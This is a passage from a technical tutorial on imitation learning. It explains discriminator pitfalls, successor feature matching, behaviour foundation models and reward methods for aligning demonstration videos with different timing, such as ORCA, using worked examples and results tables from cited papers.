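But $e$ is the largest error in any state, even a rare one. If pushing in at a merge loses a full point and no feature records it, as is often the case when a convention is broken, $e$ can be close to 1, and the extra term exceeds any possible loss.

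Syed and Schapire's bound shows that adding features requires relatively few extra demonstrations, so the engineer can include many features in linear matching, including ones for spreads and breaches of convention. Kraus and Kuckling blame their hand-picked features for part of their results and recommend removing features one at a time to see which ones affect the imitation.

### When the discriminator goes wrong

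A long list of features is riskier with a discriminator, which can use any difference between the recordings and the rollouts. If every demonstration took place on a cloudy day, the colour of the sky could separate the commuter from a learner driving in sunshine, and the learner's driving would hardly affect its reward. Kraus and Kuckling withheld the individual robots' sensor readings from their discriminator for this reason. However, a discriminator can't detect habits that show up only in the withheld inputs.

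A learner gets little guidance from a discriminator that can easily tell its behaviour from the expert's. In the swarm's foraging mission, the person steered robots efficiently between two coloured patches, and the learners could not navigate well enough to come close. The discriminator could always tell them apart, so small improvements barely raised the reward. With the common reward $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the estimated probability that the behaviour came from the expert, doubling $p$ from 0.001 to 0.002 raises the reward by only 0.001.

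Training can also oscillate, because updating the policy changes the discriminator's task and updating the discriminator changes the policy's reward. Peng and colleagues explain that the discriminator may still have a nonzero gradient at the expert's movements, which pushes the learner past them. They penalise this gradient and found the penalty crucial for stable training. They also train the discriminator on rollouts from earlier rounds, so it doesn't fit only the latest ones.

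The sign of the reward can also distort how long runs last. The reward $-\log(1-p)$ is always positive, so a longer run collects more of it. A learner that finishes in 10 steps with $p=0.5$ earns 6.9 points, while one that takes 20 steps with $p=0.4$ earns 10.2, though it is the worse imitation. The alternative $\log p$ is always negative, so it favors shorter runs. Its total is $-6.9$ for 10 steps at $p=0.5$, but $-6.0$ for 5 steps at $p=0.3$. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), which treats this problem as reward bias, also notes that the learned reward need not correspond to a true one. The log-ratio reward from the previous section can take either sign, so it does not inherently favor longer or shorter runs. When runs can end at different times, an engineer who cares about their length should compare it with the expert's before trusting any of these rewards.

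Some newer methods avoid the loop between reward and policy. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, first clone the expert with a diffusion policy, which learns the direction in which a small change would make an action more typical of the expert. If the expert is close to optimal, the action's value rises in the same direction. They use these directions to estimate the values, then derive the reward from the values. On four simulated benchmarks, including a kitchen and a robot hand, the method was two to three times faster than the fastest alternatives in most settings, with rewards of similar or better quality. It inherits the cloned policy's limitations, including any lack of memory. Successor feature matching also uses no discriminator, but it keeps the feature totals as its target and predicts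 them from each state and action onward.

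## Matching through successor features

Apprenticeship learning describes each policy by one list of feature totals, added up from the start of a run. The list can show that a driver waits too briefly at stop lines, but not which action to change. Successor features add this detail by predicting the totals that will follow each action in each state.

### From future states to future features

Peter Dayan introduced the successor representation in 1993. For a fixed policy, it records how often the learner can expect to visit each state from now on, with later visits counting for less. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

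$$M^\pi(s,s^+) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s^+\}\;\middle|\;s_0=s\right],$$

where the term in bold is 1 if the learner is in state $s^+$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. If the reward depends only on the state, the value of starting in $s$ is the reward of each state times its expected visits, added up over all states. An engineer who changes the reward can therefore calculate the policy's new value without running the policy again.

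This table has an entry for every pair of states, so 1,000 states need a million entries. In 2017, André Barreto and colleagues replaced the states with features, which also works when states are continuous. For features of the state, the successor features of a policy are

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\;\middle|\;s_0=s,\,a_0=a\right].$$

Their average over the starting states and the policy's first actions is $\mu(\pi)$, the list of totals that apprenticeship learning matches.

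The total from now on equals the present features plus the discounted total from the next step on:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \phi(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\psi^\pi(s',a')\right].$$

Temporal-difference learning uses this equation to estimate the totals from single steps. After a move from $s$ to $s'$, the learner draws an action $a'$ from its current policy, calculates $\phi(s)+\gamma\psi(s',a')$ from its existing estimates, and moves its estimate of $\psi(s,a)$ towards the result. It can do this before a run ends, and it can reuse transitions from earlier policies because the environment responds to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it.

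### A car at a stop line

A car starts at a stop line. At each step it either waits or goes, and once it is across, it stays across. The features are "waiting", which is 1 at the line, and "across", which is 1 beyond it. The discount factor is 0.5, and the expert always waits two steps.

| Steps at the line | Total for "waiting" | Total for "across" | Expert's totals minus these |
|---|---|---|---|
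| 1 | 1 | 1 | (0.5, −0.5) |
| 2 (expert) | 1.5 | 0.5 | (0, 0) |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 | (−0.25, 0.25) |

The gap in the last column can serve as the reward. A learner that waits one step earns 0.5 for each step at the line and loses 0.5 for each step beyond it, so it should wait longer. If it then waits three steps, the signs flip and it earns more by crossing sooner.

Successor features let us compare actions under this reward. For a learner that always goes at once, the totals from the far side are (0, 2). Going therefore gives totals of $(1,0)+0.5\,(0,2)=(1,1)$, and waiting one step first gives $(1,0)+0.5\,(1,1)=(1.5,0.5)$. Under the reward (0.5, −0.5), going is worth 0 and waiting is worth 0.5.

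A learner that fully maximised this reward would wait forever. Its totals would be (2, 0), and the gap would become (−0.5, 0.5). An equal mixture of these two extreme policies matches the expert's totals exactly, so apprenticeship learning could stop there, as it did with the steady pianist's fastest and slowest tempos.

A learner that changes its policy in small steps and recalculates the gap each time avoids this outcome. Suppose it has no memory and keeps waiting with probability $q$ at each step. Its total for "waiting" is $1/(1-q/2)$, which equals the expert's 1.5 when $q=2/3$. The gap is then zero and learning stops. But this learner waits a random number of steps, three on average. It leaves after one step on a third of runs, after exactly two on 22%, and after five or more on 20%.

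Discounting makes the matching learner's average wait too long, as it did for the ten-step pause under occupancy matching. The third step at the line adds 0.25 to the total and the fourth adds only 0.125, so a long wait adds little more than a medium one, and several extra steps are needed to make up for one missing step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the learner's average wait falls to 2.01 steps.

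The waits remain random at any discount factor unless the state also counts the steps since the car stopped.

### How Successor Feature Matching works

Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, applied this idea to simulated animals and walkers. Their method, SFM for short, repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy and store its transitions in a replay buffer, which also holds transitions from earlier policies.
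2. Update the successor features by temporal-difference learning.
3. Calculate the gap between the expert's totals and the learner's.
4. Change the policy slightly in the direction that closes the gap.
5. Update the neural network that computes the features.

#### The most revealing reward

For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, an adversarial discriminator's search for the reward that best separates expert from learner has an exact answer. Write $g=\mu_E-\mu(\pi)$ for the gap in totals. If the weights $w$ have norm at most $B$, the expert's advantage is

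$$w\cdot g \;\le\; B\,\|g\|,$$

and it reaches this limit when $w$ points in the same direction as $g$. The best discriminating reward is therefore $\phi(s)\cdot g$, up to scale. Jain and colleagues call these weights the "witness". The reward still changes whenever the policy does, but SFM can calculate it directly instead of training a second network to keep up.

#### Estimating the learner's totals

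The expert's totals come straight from the demonstrations. Averaging complete rollouts would give the learner's totals too, but this estimate is very noisy when the discount factor is close to 1. Jain and colleagues instead use transitions from the replay buffer. Let $v(s)$ be the current policy's successor features in state $s$, averaged over its actions there. Along any run,

$$\left[v(s_0)-\gamma v(s_1)\right]+\gamma\left[v(s_1)-\gamma v(s_2)\right]+\cdots = v(s_0),$$

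because everything after the first term cancels. This is true even if a different policy produced the run. Dividing by the sum of the weights turns it into an average over transitions:

$$\mu(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,s')}\left[v(s)-\gamma v(s')\right].$$

The average must weight a transition at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. The published pseudocode samples transitions from the buffer with no mention of these weights. For the car that crosses at once, an unweighted average over a long run would consist almost entirely of steps on the far side and give totals of about (0, 2) instead of (1, 1). Leaving out the weights probably matters little for an animal that repeats the same gait throughout a run, but it could badly misrepresent a pause near the start.

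#### Improving the policy

The product $\psi(s,a)\cdot w$ is the value of an action under the current reward, so SFM needs no separate value network. For a policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$, the gradient is

$$w\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;\psi(s,a)\right],$$

with states from the replay buffer and actions from the current policy. It raises the probability of actions whose future features help to close the gap. At the stop line, it raises the probability of waiting when $q$ is below 2/3 and lowers it when $q$ is above. For policies that output one exact action, such as a set of joint torques, SFM instead shifts the action in the direction that most increases $\psi\cdot w$.

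#### Choosing the base features

SFM learns its features during training, so the engineer doesn't list them. Since they depend only on the state, recordings without actions are enough. Jain and colleagues tried six ways to obtain them:

- a network with random weights that never changes;
- an autoencoder, which compresses the state so that a second network can reconstruct it;
- a forward model, which predicts the next state from the features and the action;
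- an inverse model, which predicts the action from the features of two consecutive states;
- Hilbert representations, in which the distance between two states' features approximates the number of steps between them;
- adversarial features, which separate the learner's states from the expert's as far as possible.

None of these objectives requires the features to capture regular timing or courtesy at a merge, so the features may leave out the property an engineer cares about. The engineer can add hand-written features to the learned ones if the recordings contain the information needed to compute them.

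### Results from a single recording

Jain and colleagues tested SFM on ten tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, a standard set of simulated movement problems. The tasks involved a cheetah, a four-legged robot and a two-legged walker. Each learner received one demonstration from a program trained by reinforcement learning, then practised for a million steps. The researchers repeated every experiment with ten random seeds.

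SFM's mean score was 16% higher than its competitors' on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1. The table shows unscaled returns, averaged over the ten tasks, out of a maximum of 1,000. The last column comes from a second test that used a weaker reinforcement learning algorithm, TD3, instead of its successor, TD7.

| Method | Needs expert actions | Main test | Weaker algorithm |
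|---|---|---|---|
| SFM | No | 810 | 793 |
| GAIfO (adversarial, compares pairs of consecutive states) | No | 676 | 562 |
| Moment matching (adversarial, compares single states) | No | 624 | 420 |
| OPOLO (adversarial, also guesses the expert's actions) | No | 613 | – |
| Behaviour cloning | Yes | 139 | – |
| IQ-Learn (infers the expert's values) | Yes | 122 | – |

SFM lost only 2% of its average return with the weaker algorithm, while the two adversarial methods lost 17% and 33%. This supports Jain and colleagues' argument that SFM is about as stable as the reinforcement learning algorithm it uses. SFM also worked without the gradient penalties and special optimiser that the adversarial methods needed.

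SFM had the best average on six of the ten tasks, and its advantage was largest on the four-legged robot. Moment matching did better than SFM at making the cheetah run (782 against 649) and the four-legged robot walk (845 against 760). OPOLO did better on two walker tasks.

The choice of features mattered as much as the choice of method:

| Base features | Cheetah | Four-legged robot | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
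| Forward model | 797 | 793 | 834 |
| Adversarial | 593 | 781 | 750 |
| Autoencoder | 762 | 639 | 747 |
| Inverse model | 765 | 155 | 850 |
| Random | 654 | 605 | 452 |
| Hilbert | 681 | 210 | 786 |

The forward model was the only choice that worked well on all three bodies. Hilbert representations did poorly on the four-legged robot, although they measure distance in time and so would seem well suited to tempo. Jain and colleagues suspect that such distances are hard to learn while the data keep changing.

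The experts in these tests were memoryless programs, and the scores measured task reward rather than style, so the tests don't show whether a memoryless learner can reproduce pauses or rhythms that depend on memory. The results show that totals calculated from one recording, without actions, can be enough to learn a complicated movement.

SFM still has to discover useful behaviour by practising. If the car has never waited at the line, the replay buffer contains no transition for waiting, so the estimate for that action is a guess. Jain and colleagues suggest combining SFM with exploration methods, or with resets, which start some rollouts in states the learner might not reach by itself.

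### Finding every achievable total

Before training a policy, an engineer may want to know whether any policy can match a demonstration. *Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) computes the successor features of all policies together. In a fully visible environment, this gives each state $s$ a set $\Phi(s)$ containing every list of feature totals that some policy can achieve from that state.

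At the stop line, the car can achieve any totals on the straight segment from (1, 1), for going at once, to (2, 0), for waiting forever. From the far side it can achieve only (0, 2). In general, the sets satisfy a recursive equation like the one for a single policy:

$$\Phi(s) = \operatorname{conv}\bigcup_a\left[\phi(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')\right].$$

The union collects the results of each first action. "conv" also includes all mixtures of these results, since a policy can choose between actions at random.

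No policy can match the expert's totals if they lie outside the set for the starting state, which may happen if the learner's body is slower than the expert's. If they lie inside the set, Brantley and colleagues' algorithm produces a policy that matches them. This policy keeps track of the totals it still has to achieve. At each step, it expresses them as a mixture of totals achievable by starting with particular actions, samples one of those actions, and calculates new target totals for the next state.

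For the expert's totals of (1.5, 0.5), the car can choose "wait" with certainty. Subtracting the waiting step's (1, 0) leaves (0.5, 0.5), and dividing that by the discount factor gives a new target of (1, 1). The car can meet that target only by going at once, so it waits exactly two steps, like the expert.

The algorithm also allows other mixtures that match the totals just as well. The car can go with probability 1/3 and otherwise wait with the same target as before, which reproduces the memoryless learner's random pauses. It can also choose with equal probability between going at once and waiting forever. If the engineer knows that the expert is steady, preferring the mixture with the least randomness gives the right tempo, but if the expert varies the length of the pause, the same preference would remove that variation.

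The method doesn't scale to large problems because the exact set can grow faster than exponentially with the length of the run. With two actions and two possible observations per step, there are 128 deterministic plans for three steps and about 2.1 billion for five. Brantley and colleagues therefore store only the most extreme points in a limited number of directions. They tested this on a car in a valley, reduced to a 12-by-12 grid of states, and on an 18-by-18 grid world. Some error remained in directions they hadn't stored, and it grew when they added features or hid part of the state. The algorithm also needs an accurate model of the environment, so it is mainly useful for small problems, where it can check a target exactly.

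### Rewarding what the expert does often

SFM needs to practise in the environment. Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025), in *SR-Reward*, learn a reward from recordings alone, then pass it to an offline reinforcement learning algorithm, which trains a policy on the same recordings. They estimate the expert's successor features by temporal-difference learning and use the length of the resulting vector as the reward:

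$$r(s,a) = \left\|\psi^{E}(s,a)\right\|_2.$$

The reward tends to be high where the expert spends a lot of time. Neural networks often overestimate values far from their training data, so Azad and colleagues also add small random noise to the recorded states and actions, and train the network to give lower rewards the further the noisy versions are from the originals. This protection works only near the demonstrations, and they recommend the method for offline use.

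They tested the reward with two offline algorithms. With one of them, SparseQL, it scored slightly below the environment's true reward on four walking tasks and above it on three of four robot-hand tasks. Three harder robot-arm tasks had no recorded reward, so they compared the results with behaviour cloning instead.

| Task | Behaviour cloning | SR-Reward with SparseQL |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 91.8 | 96.7 |
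| Stack two cubes | 51.4 | 71.0 |
| Turn a tap | 20.3 | 51.6 |

Azad and colleagues kept the version of each method's policy that scored best in evaluation rollouts. An engineer who has no reward and can't run the policy safely would need another way to choose a version.

Rewarding behaviour that is common in the demonstrations doesn't make the learner match how often it occurs. In a simplified version with only the two stop-line features, the reward is 1.58 for waiting, 1.41 for going and 2 for each step on the far side. The best policy goes at once, because the reward is highest across the line, where the expert spends most of its time. In SFM, the reward would change sign before the learner went too far in either direction, but a reward calculated once from the expert stays the same whatever the learner does. Offline algorithms usually stay close to the recorded actions, which reduces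 the effect of the preference for going early but doesn't remove it. SR-Reward therefore suits tasks in which the expert's frequent states indicate success, but it is a poor choice when the learner needs to reproduce a pause.

### Preparing for many demonstrations

SFM and SR-Reward must be trained again for each new expert. Successor feature sets avoid this but are practical only in small environments with a known model. A behaviour foundation model also learns about the environment once, from a large collection of movements without rewards, and can then imitate a new demonstration in seconds or minutes. Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, using successor measures, which extend Dayan's table to continuous states.

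The model learns two functions. $F(s,a,z)$ describes the future after action $a$ in state $s$, and $B(s')$ describes a possible future state $s'$. Both are lists of $d$ numbers, and their product

$$F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s')$$

approximates the expected discounted number of visits to $s'$, relative to how common $s'$ is in the training data. The vector $z$, also with $d$ numbers, selects one policy $\pi_z$ from a large family. In each state, $\pi_z$ takes the action with the highest value of $F(s,a,z)\cdot z$. If the model were exact, the best policy for a reward $r$ would be the one with $z=\mathbb{E}[r(s)B(s)]$, averaged over the training data.

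Imitating an expert then means finding a suitable $z$ while the two functions stay fixed. The simplest method averages $B$ over the demonstrated states, which amounts to rewarding the states the expert visited. Other methods adjust $z$ step by step until $\pi_z$ predicts the expert's actions or matches the expert's feature totals.

Pirotta and colleagues gave each method one demonstration on tasks from the DeepMind Control suite. The scores below are average returns as a percentage of the expert's.

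| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Foundation model, aiming at later states in the demonstration | 76.6 |
| Foundation model, averaging $B$ over the expert's states | 68.8 |
| Foundation model, predicting the expert's actions | 68.2 |
| Foundation model, matching feature totals | 50.9 |
| TD3-IL, the best conventional offline method | 70.0 |
| Ordinary behaviour cloning | 30.9 |

Averaging $B$ took less than five seconds and predicting actions took about a minute, compared with 3 hours 14 minutes for ordinary behaviour cloning and just over seven hours for TD3-IL. These times exclude pre-training, so the approach makes sense for an engineer who expects many demonstrations on the same robot.

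Feature matching scored lowest of the foundation-model methods in the table. But the scores measure task reward, not how well each method preserves the way the expert moves. A policy that is optimal for roughly the right reward can score well even if its feature totals differ from the expert's.

#### Matching from every state

Pirotta and colleagues match the feature totals that follow every state in the demonstration, instead of only those that follow the start. They give an example with two states and two policies, one that stays in its current state and one that switches at every step. If the starting state is random, both policies spend half their time in each state on average, but their futures differ when they start from a particular state.

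This also changes the result at the stop line. When the expert first stops, its future feature totals are (1.5, 0.5), and one step later they are (1, 1). A memoryless learner has the same expected totals at both steps, so its best compromise is (1.25, 0.75).

| What a memoryless learner matches | Probability of waiting again | Average wait | Chance of waiting exactly two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
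| The expert's actions | 0.50 | 2 steps | 25% |
| Totals from the start | 0.67 | 3 steps | 22% |
| Totals from every state | 0.40 | 1.7 steps | 24% |

None of the objectives makes up for the missing count, but matching from every state reveals the problem. Its squared error, averaged over the two steps at the line, can't fall below 0.125, whereas matching only from the start leaves no error. If the expert always does the same thing, an error that remains after thorough training suggests that the state lacks memory or that no policy in the family fits. If the expert acts at random, some error remains even when neither is true.

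Averaging $B$ over the expert's states ignores their order. This did no harm in Pirotta and colleagues' tests because the states included speeds. Where order matters, they suggest training the model on pairs of consecutive states.

#### What the pre-training has to cover

The model can imitate only the policies in its family. Each is memoryless and approximately optimal for some reward that the features in $B$ can express, so an expert's steady, medium pace may be missing if those features don't single it out. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) describes a related weakness: the limited number of features blurs the reward between nearby places. This could make it hard to stop at a line instead of a metre past it. The paper also notes that the original models had worked only on toy problems and fairly simple walking tasks.

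The rewards used in pre-training also matter. Most models are trained on random values of $z$. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) prove in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* that with $d$ features, the average variance in return between policies is the total variance of their feature totals divided by $d$. If policies differ in only five directions, with a variance of 1 in each, a model with 100 features has an average variance of 0.05. Good and bad policies then get almost the same return, and noise can hide the difference.

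Bendib and colleagues instead add up the discounted features in each segment of recorded behaviour and use the result, scaled to length 1, as a value of $z$. This improved performance on new rewards by 20% on average. The recordings also determine which behaviours the model is trained to produce, so an engineer who wants to imitate a particular style later should include similar movements in the pre-training data.

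#### When the robot or the floor changes

A foundation model's predictions assume that actions keep having the same effects. Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar (2026), in *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins*, consider changes such as lower friction or worn motors. If the probabilities of the next state change by at most $\varepsilon'$ in total variation, the share of time that the expert's policy spends in any set of states changes by at most

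$$\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon'}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, a change of 0.001 at each step can move almost 10% of the expert's discounted time to other states.

Their remedy changes the search for $z$ and leaves the pre-trained model unchanged. The simpler of two versions minimises the worst average error that could result if some share of the expert's visits moved to other recorded states. Suppose the learner makes an error of 1 at one step in 1,000 and no error elsewhere. Its average error is 0.001, but if 10% of the visits can move to that step, the worst case is about 0.1. The objective therefore gives much more weight to rare failures, including a broken convention, without requiring a list of the situations that matter, but it gives the same weight to recording errors.

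The second version allows only changes in visits that the expert's policy could produce under some new dynamics. It is less pessimistic but takes more computation. Agrawal and colleagues report that both versions clearly outperformed the standard search when the dynamics of three simulated environments changed, and remained competitive when the dynamics stayed the same.

#### Following a whole movement

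A single $z$ selects one policy for the whole run, which is enough for steady walking but not for a dance with several different parts. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) presents Meta Motivo, a model that controls a simulated humanoid and was trained with motion-capture recordings that contained no actions. It can follow a recorded motion, reach a pose or maximise a new reward, and its reported results are competitive with those of methods built for each task.

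*BFM-Zero* (2025) extends this approach to humanoid robots. To follow a recording, it calculates a new vector at each step from the next stretch of the recording:

$$z_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+H} B(s_{t'}),$$

where $H$ is the number of steps it looks ahead. The moving window supplies the memory that a single memoryless policy lacks, because the recording's clock determines when each part of the movement begins. For example, a pause ends when the next movement enters the window and begins to dominate the sum. The sum itself still ignores the order of states within the window, so a long window can blur short rhythms.

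The researchers compared a version that had extra information about the simulator with one that lacked it and ran under randomly varied physics. The second version scored 26% lower on new rewards, but its average error in joint positions was only about 2.5% higher when it followed recorded motions.

Later work changes how the model selects movements. *BFMTrack* (2026) optimises the whole sequence of vectors for a given motion, and *OMG* (2026) generates the motion to follow from language, audio or a person's movements. The term "behaviour foundation model" has also become broader. *Physical AI* (2026) applies it to controllers that learn by tracking motions and don't use successor measures.

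A moving window fixes the tempo only as long as the robot keeps up. If someone bumps into the robot and it loses half a second, the window moves on, and the robot has to skip part of the movement or hurry to catch up. An error that compares joint positions at the same instant also penalises a robot that performs every movement correctly but half a second late.

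## Aligning trajectories whose timing differs

To fairly judge a robot that lags behind the expert, an engineer first has to work out which moments of the two runs correspond.

Alignment is hardest when the learner has only one video of the expert, with no record of the actions, and moves at a different speed. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. Without actions, behaviour cloning has nothing to predict. *Mimicking Better by Matching the Approximate Action Distribution* (Cândido Ramos, Blondé and colleagues, 2024) estimates the missing actions with an inverse model. But if the expert moves twice as fast as the learner can, the learner may have no action that produces the same movement.

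A common alternative is to turn the video into a reward. An image network converts each frame into a list of numbers, and the distance $d(o_t,\tilde o_j)$ between two lists measures how different the learner's frame $t$ looks from the expert's frame $j$. The learner's reward at frame $t$ is

$$r_t = -\sum_j \mu_{t,j}\, d(o_t,\tilde o_j),$$

where $\mu_{t,j}$ is the weight with which the method pairs the two frames. The methods below differ in how they choose these weights.

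### Three ways to pair frames

Optimal transport pairs the learner's frames with the expert's so that the total weighted distance is as small as possible, with equal weight on each frame within a trajectory. It ignores the order of the frames. If the expert visits A, B and C, a learner that visits C, B and A gets the same reward as one that visits them in the expert's order, because every frame still has an exact match. The distance compares single frames, whose features can't encode order unless the state includes some memory.

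Dynamic time warping comes from speech recognition, where it matches a word spoken slowly to the same word spoken quickly. It pairs the first frames of the two recordings, and likewise the last frames, and the pairing in between never goes backwards in time. A frame can be paired with any number of frames in the other recording.

TemporalOT is optimal transport in which each of the learner's frames can pair only with expert frames from about the same point in the run. This mostly restores the order of the frames, but every expert frame still gets an equal share of the learner's time.

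Huey and colleagues give a small grid world in which each method fails. A corridor with cells numbered 0 to 5 shows the faults of the last two methods. The expert's video has three frames, at cells 0, 1 and 5. The learner has six frames and moves at most one cell per step, so it can reach cell 5 only if it never stops. Distance is measured in cells, and the costs below leave out the smoothing term that TemporalOT normally includes.

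| Learner's cells | Outcome | Time warping cost | TemporalOT cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 1 2 3 4 5 | Reaches the goal | 4 | 5 |
| 0 1 1 1 1 1 | Stalls at the second subgoal | 4 | 9 |
| 0 1 1 1 1 2 | Stalls, then takes one step | 3 | 8 |
| 0 0 1 2 3 4 | Starts late, ends a cell short | 4 | 4 |

Under dynamic time warping, a learner that stalls has no greater distance from the demonstration than one that reaches the goal. Only the last frame adds to the stalled learner's distance, while the cells along the way add to the distance of the learner that walks to the goal. A learner that takes a single step at the end has an even smaller distance.

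TemporalOT penalises stalling, but it gives its best score to a run that never finishes the task. It pairs two of the learner's frames with each of the expert's, which favours spending a third of the time near each of three subgoals. A learner that lingers at the start then runs out of time to finish.

### Rewarding subgoals in order

Huey and colleagues propose a reward called ORCA, short for "ordered coverage alignment". It treats each of the video's $J$ frames as a subgoal. The probability that the learner is at subgoal $j$ at step $t$ is $P_{t,j}=e^{-\lambda d(o_t,\tilde o_j)}$, where $\lambda$ sets how strict the match has to be. ORCA then calculates the coverage $C_{t,j}$, the probability that the learner has reached the first $j$ subgoals in order by step $t$:

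$$C_{t,j}=\max\left\{C_{t-1,j},\;\; C_{t,j-1}\,P_{t,j}\right\},$$

starting from $C_{t,0}=1$ and $C_{0,j}=0$ for $j\ge 1$. The first term keeps the coverage the learner already has. The second extends the coverage of the earlier subgoals by the current match with subgoal $j$. The reward at step $t$ is $C_{t,J-1}P_{t,J}$, so the learner has to stay at the last subgoal to keep earning it.

Suppose the subgoals are A, B and C, and $P$ is 0.9 when the learner is at a subgoal and 0.1 when it is elsewhere.

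| Step | In order: position | Coverage of A | Coverage of A, B | Reward | Reversed: position | Coverage of A | Coverage of A, B | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.009 | C | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| 2 | B | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.081 | B | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| 3 | C | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | A | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.009 |

The final reward is 0.729 in the right order and 0.009 in reverse. Optimal transport gives both runs the same average distance, 0.105. In the corridor, with $\lambda=1$, the total ORCA reward is 1.57 for the learner that reaches the goal, 0.58 for the one that starts late and 0.09 for the one that stalls.

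ORCA multiplies the matches together, so even a perfect run earns little reward when the video is long. If each subgoal matches at 0.9, the final reward is 0.35 after ten subgoals but 0.00003 after 100. For the same reason, a single frame that the learner can't reproduce ruins the reward for the whole run.

### How well ORCA works

Huey and colleagues tested ORCA on ten tasks from Meta-world, a set of simulated robot-arm problems such as opening a door or pushing a bottle with a stick. They kept the first fifth of each video at its original speed and made the rest five to ten times faster. The score is the number of steps a learner spends in a successful state divided by the expert's number, so a learner that finishes sooner than the expert can score above 1.

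In four further tasks, a simulated humanoid had to move its arms into a given pose without falling over. The score was the number of successful steps out of 120. Each video had only ten frames, interpolated between the first and last poses, and the humanoid was too unstable to follow them at that speed. Standard image networks gave distances that were too noisy for these tasks, so the researchers trained a network to predict joint positions and added a reward for staying upright.

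| Reward | Meta-world, altered speed | Meta-world, original speed | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic time warping | 0.01 | 0.21 | 5.1 |
| Optimal transport | 0.04 | 0.47 | 14.7 |
| TemporalOT | 0.11 | 0.43 | 6.55 |
| Hand-written checklist of subgoals | 0.16 | 0.26 | 10.4 |
| ORCA alone | 0.49 | 0.33 | 62.7 |
| ORCA after pre-training on TemporalOT | 0.50 | 0.57 | 43.3 |

On the altered videos, ORCA averaged 0.50, compared with 0.11 for the best frame-pairing method. Scores varied widely between tasks. With pre-training, the learner scored 1.25 at pushing the bottle with the stick but almost nothing at pushing a small cylinder, throwing a basketball into a hoop or inserting a block into a hole. On the humanoid tasks, Huey and colleagues compare ORCA's 43.3 with TemporalOT's 6.55 and report a 6.6-fold improvement. But ordinary optimal transport did better than TemporalOT on those tasks,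 so the gain over the best frame-pairing method is about threefold.

Pre-training means spending the first half of training on the TemporalOT reward. It helps because ORCA gives partial credit for being near a subgoal. In the stick task, the arm starts close to the stick, so a learner trained on ORCA alone can skip picking it up, go straight for the bottle and still collect much of the reward. With pre-training, the learner first learns from TemporalOT to spend time on every subgoal, then learns from ORCA to finish the task. On the humanoid tasks, the learner learned almost nothing from TemporalOT, so the half of training spent on it was mostly wasted.

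In another test, the researchers split the videos of three Meta-world tasks into five segments, then sped up one or three segments by up to ten times or slowed them down by up to six times. TemporalOT's score fell sharply with any change in timing, while ORCA scored higher at every level of change. Slowing the videos hurt ORCA more than speeding them up. When ORCA failed, the arm usually followed the general motion but missed a detail, such as lining up the gripper, probably because the image distance depends mostly on the arm's large movements.

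An earlier method avoids pairing frames. Freymuth and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Versatile Behavior from Demonstrations by Matching Geometric Descriptors*, summarised whole paths by a few geometric quantities and trained a mixture of movement patterns to match how those quantities varied across human demonstrations. This preserves the different ways people do a task and carries over to new arrangements of the objects. It preserves pace only if at least one of the quantities measures time.

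### Order without tempo

A learner that moves through the subgoals at half speed, visiting A, A, B, B, C, C, also ends with a reward of 0.729. ORCA's reward doesn't depend on the video's timing, so a learner can use it to learn a task from a badly timed video but not to learn the tempo of a demonstration.

In practice it makes the learner rush, because the learner collects the reward at every step. Over six steps, the half-speed run earns 1.64 in total, while a run that goes A, B, C and then stays at C earns 3.01, even if the expert took two steps over each subgoal.

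The learner also doesn't have to reproduce the expert's pauses. If the expert waits at A for ten frames, the video contains ten nearly identical subgoals, but the learner can cover them all in one step because the recursion lets a single frame match several subgoals in a row. Detours take time but carry no other penalty, so a learner that goes back to A between B and C still ends at 0.729.

The engineer therefore must decide whether the expert's pace is noise or something the learner should copy. Pace is mostly noise when it comes from the recording method. People who steer a robot remotely, for example, move cautiously because they can't feel what it touches and often can't see the whole scene. In *DemoSpeedup*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) noticed this caution even in operators with more than 100 hours of practice. Pace is worth copying when the physics of the task requires it or when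 other people plan around it.

### Running faster than the demonstrations

Much recent work in robotics treats the operator's pace as noise and tries to make the robot move faster than the operator did. The simplest way is to drop every second frame from the recordings, but a dropped frame may be one in which the operator corrected the gripper's position. A robot can also speed up in the wrong place. *VOLT* (2026), which uses a vision-language model to choose which stretches to accelerate, gives the example of a robot that spills water by moving too fast while carrying a cup.

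Guo and colleagues use the recordings themselves to find stretches that are safe to speed up. They train an ordinary policy and sample many actions from it at each frame. Where the samples agree, the operators probably had to be precise, so the method speeds up those stretches less than the ones where the samples vary. A new policy then learns from the shortened recordings.

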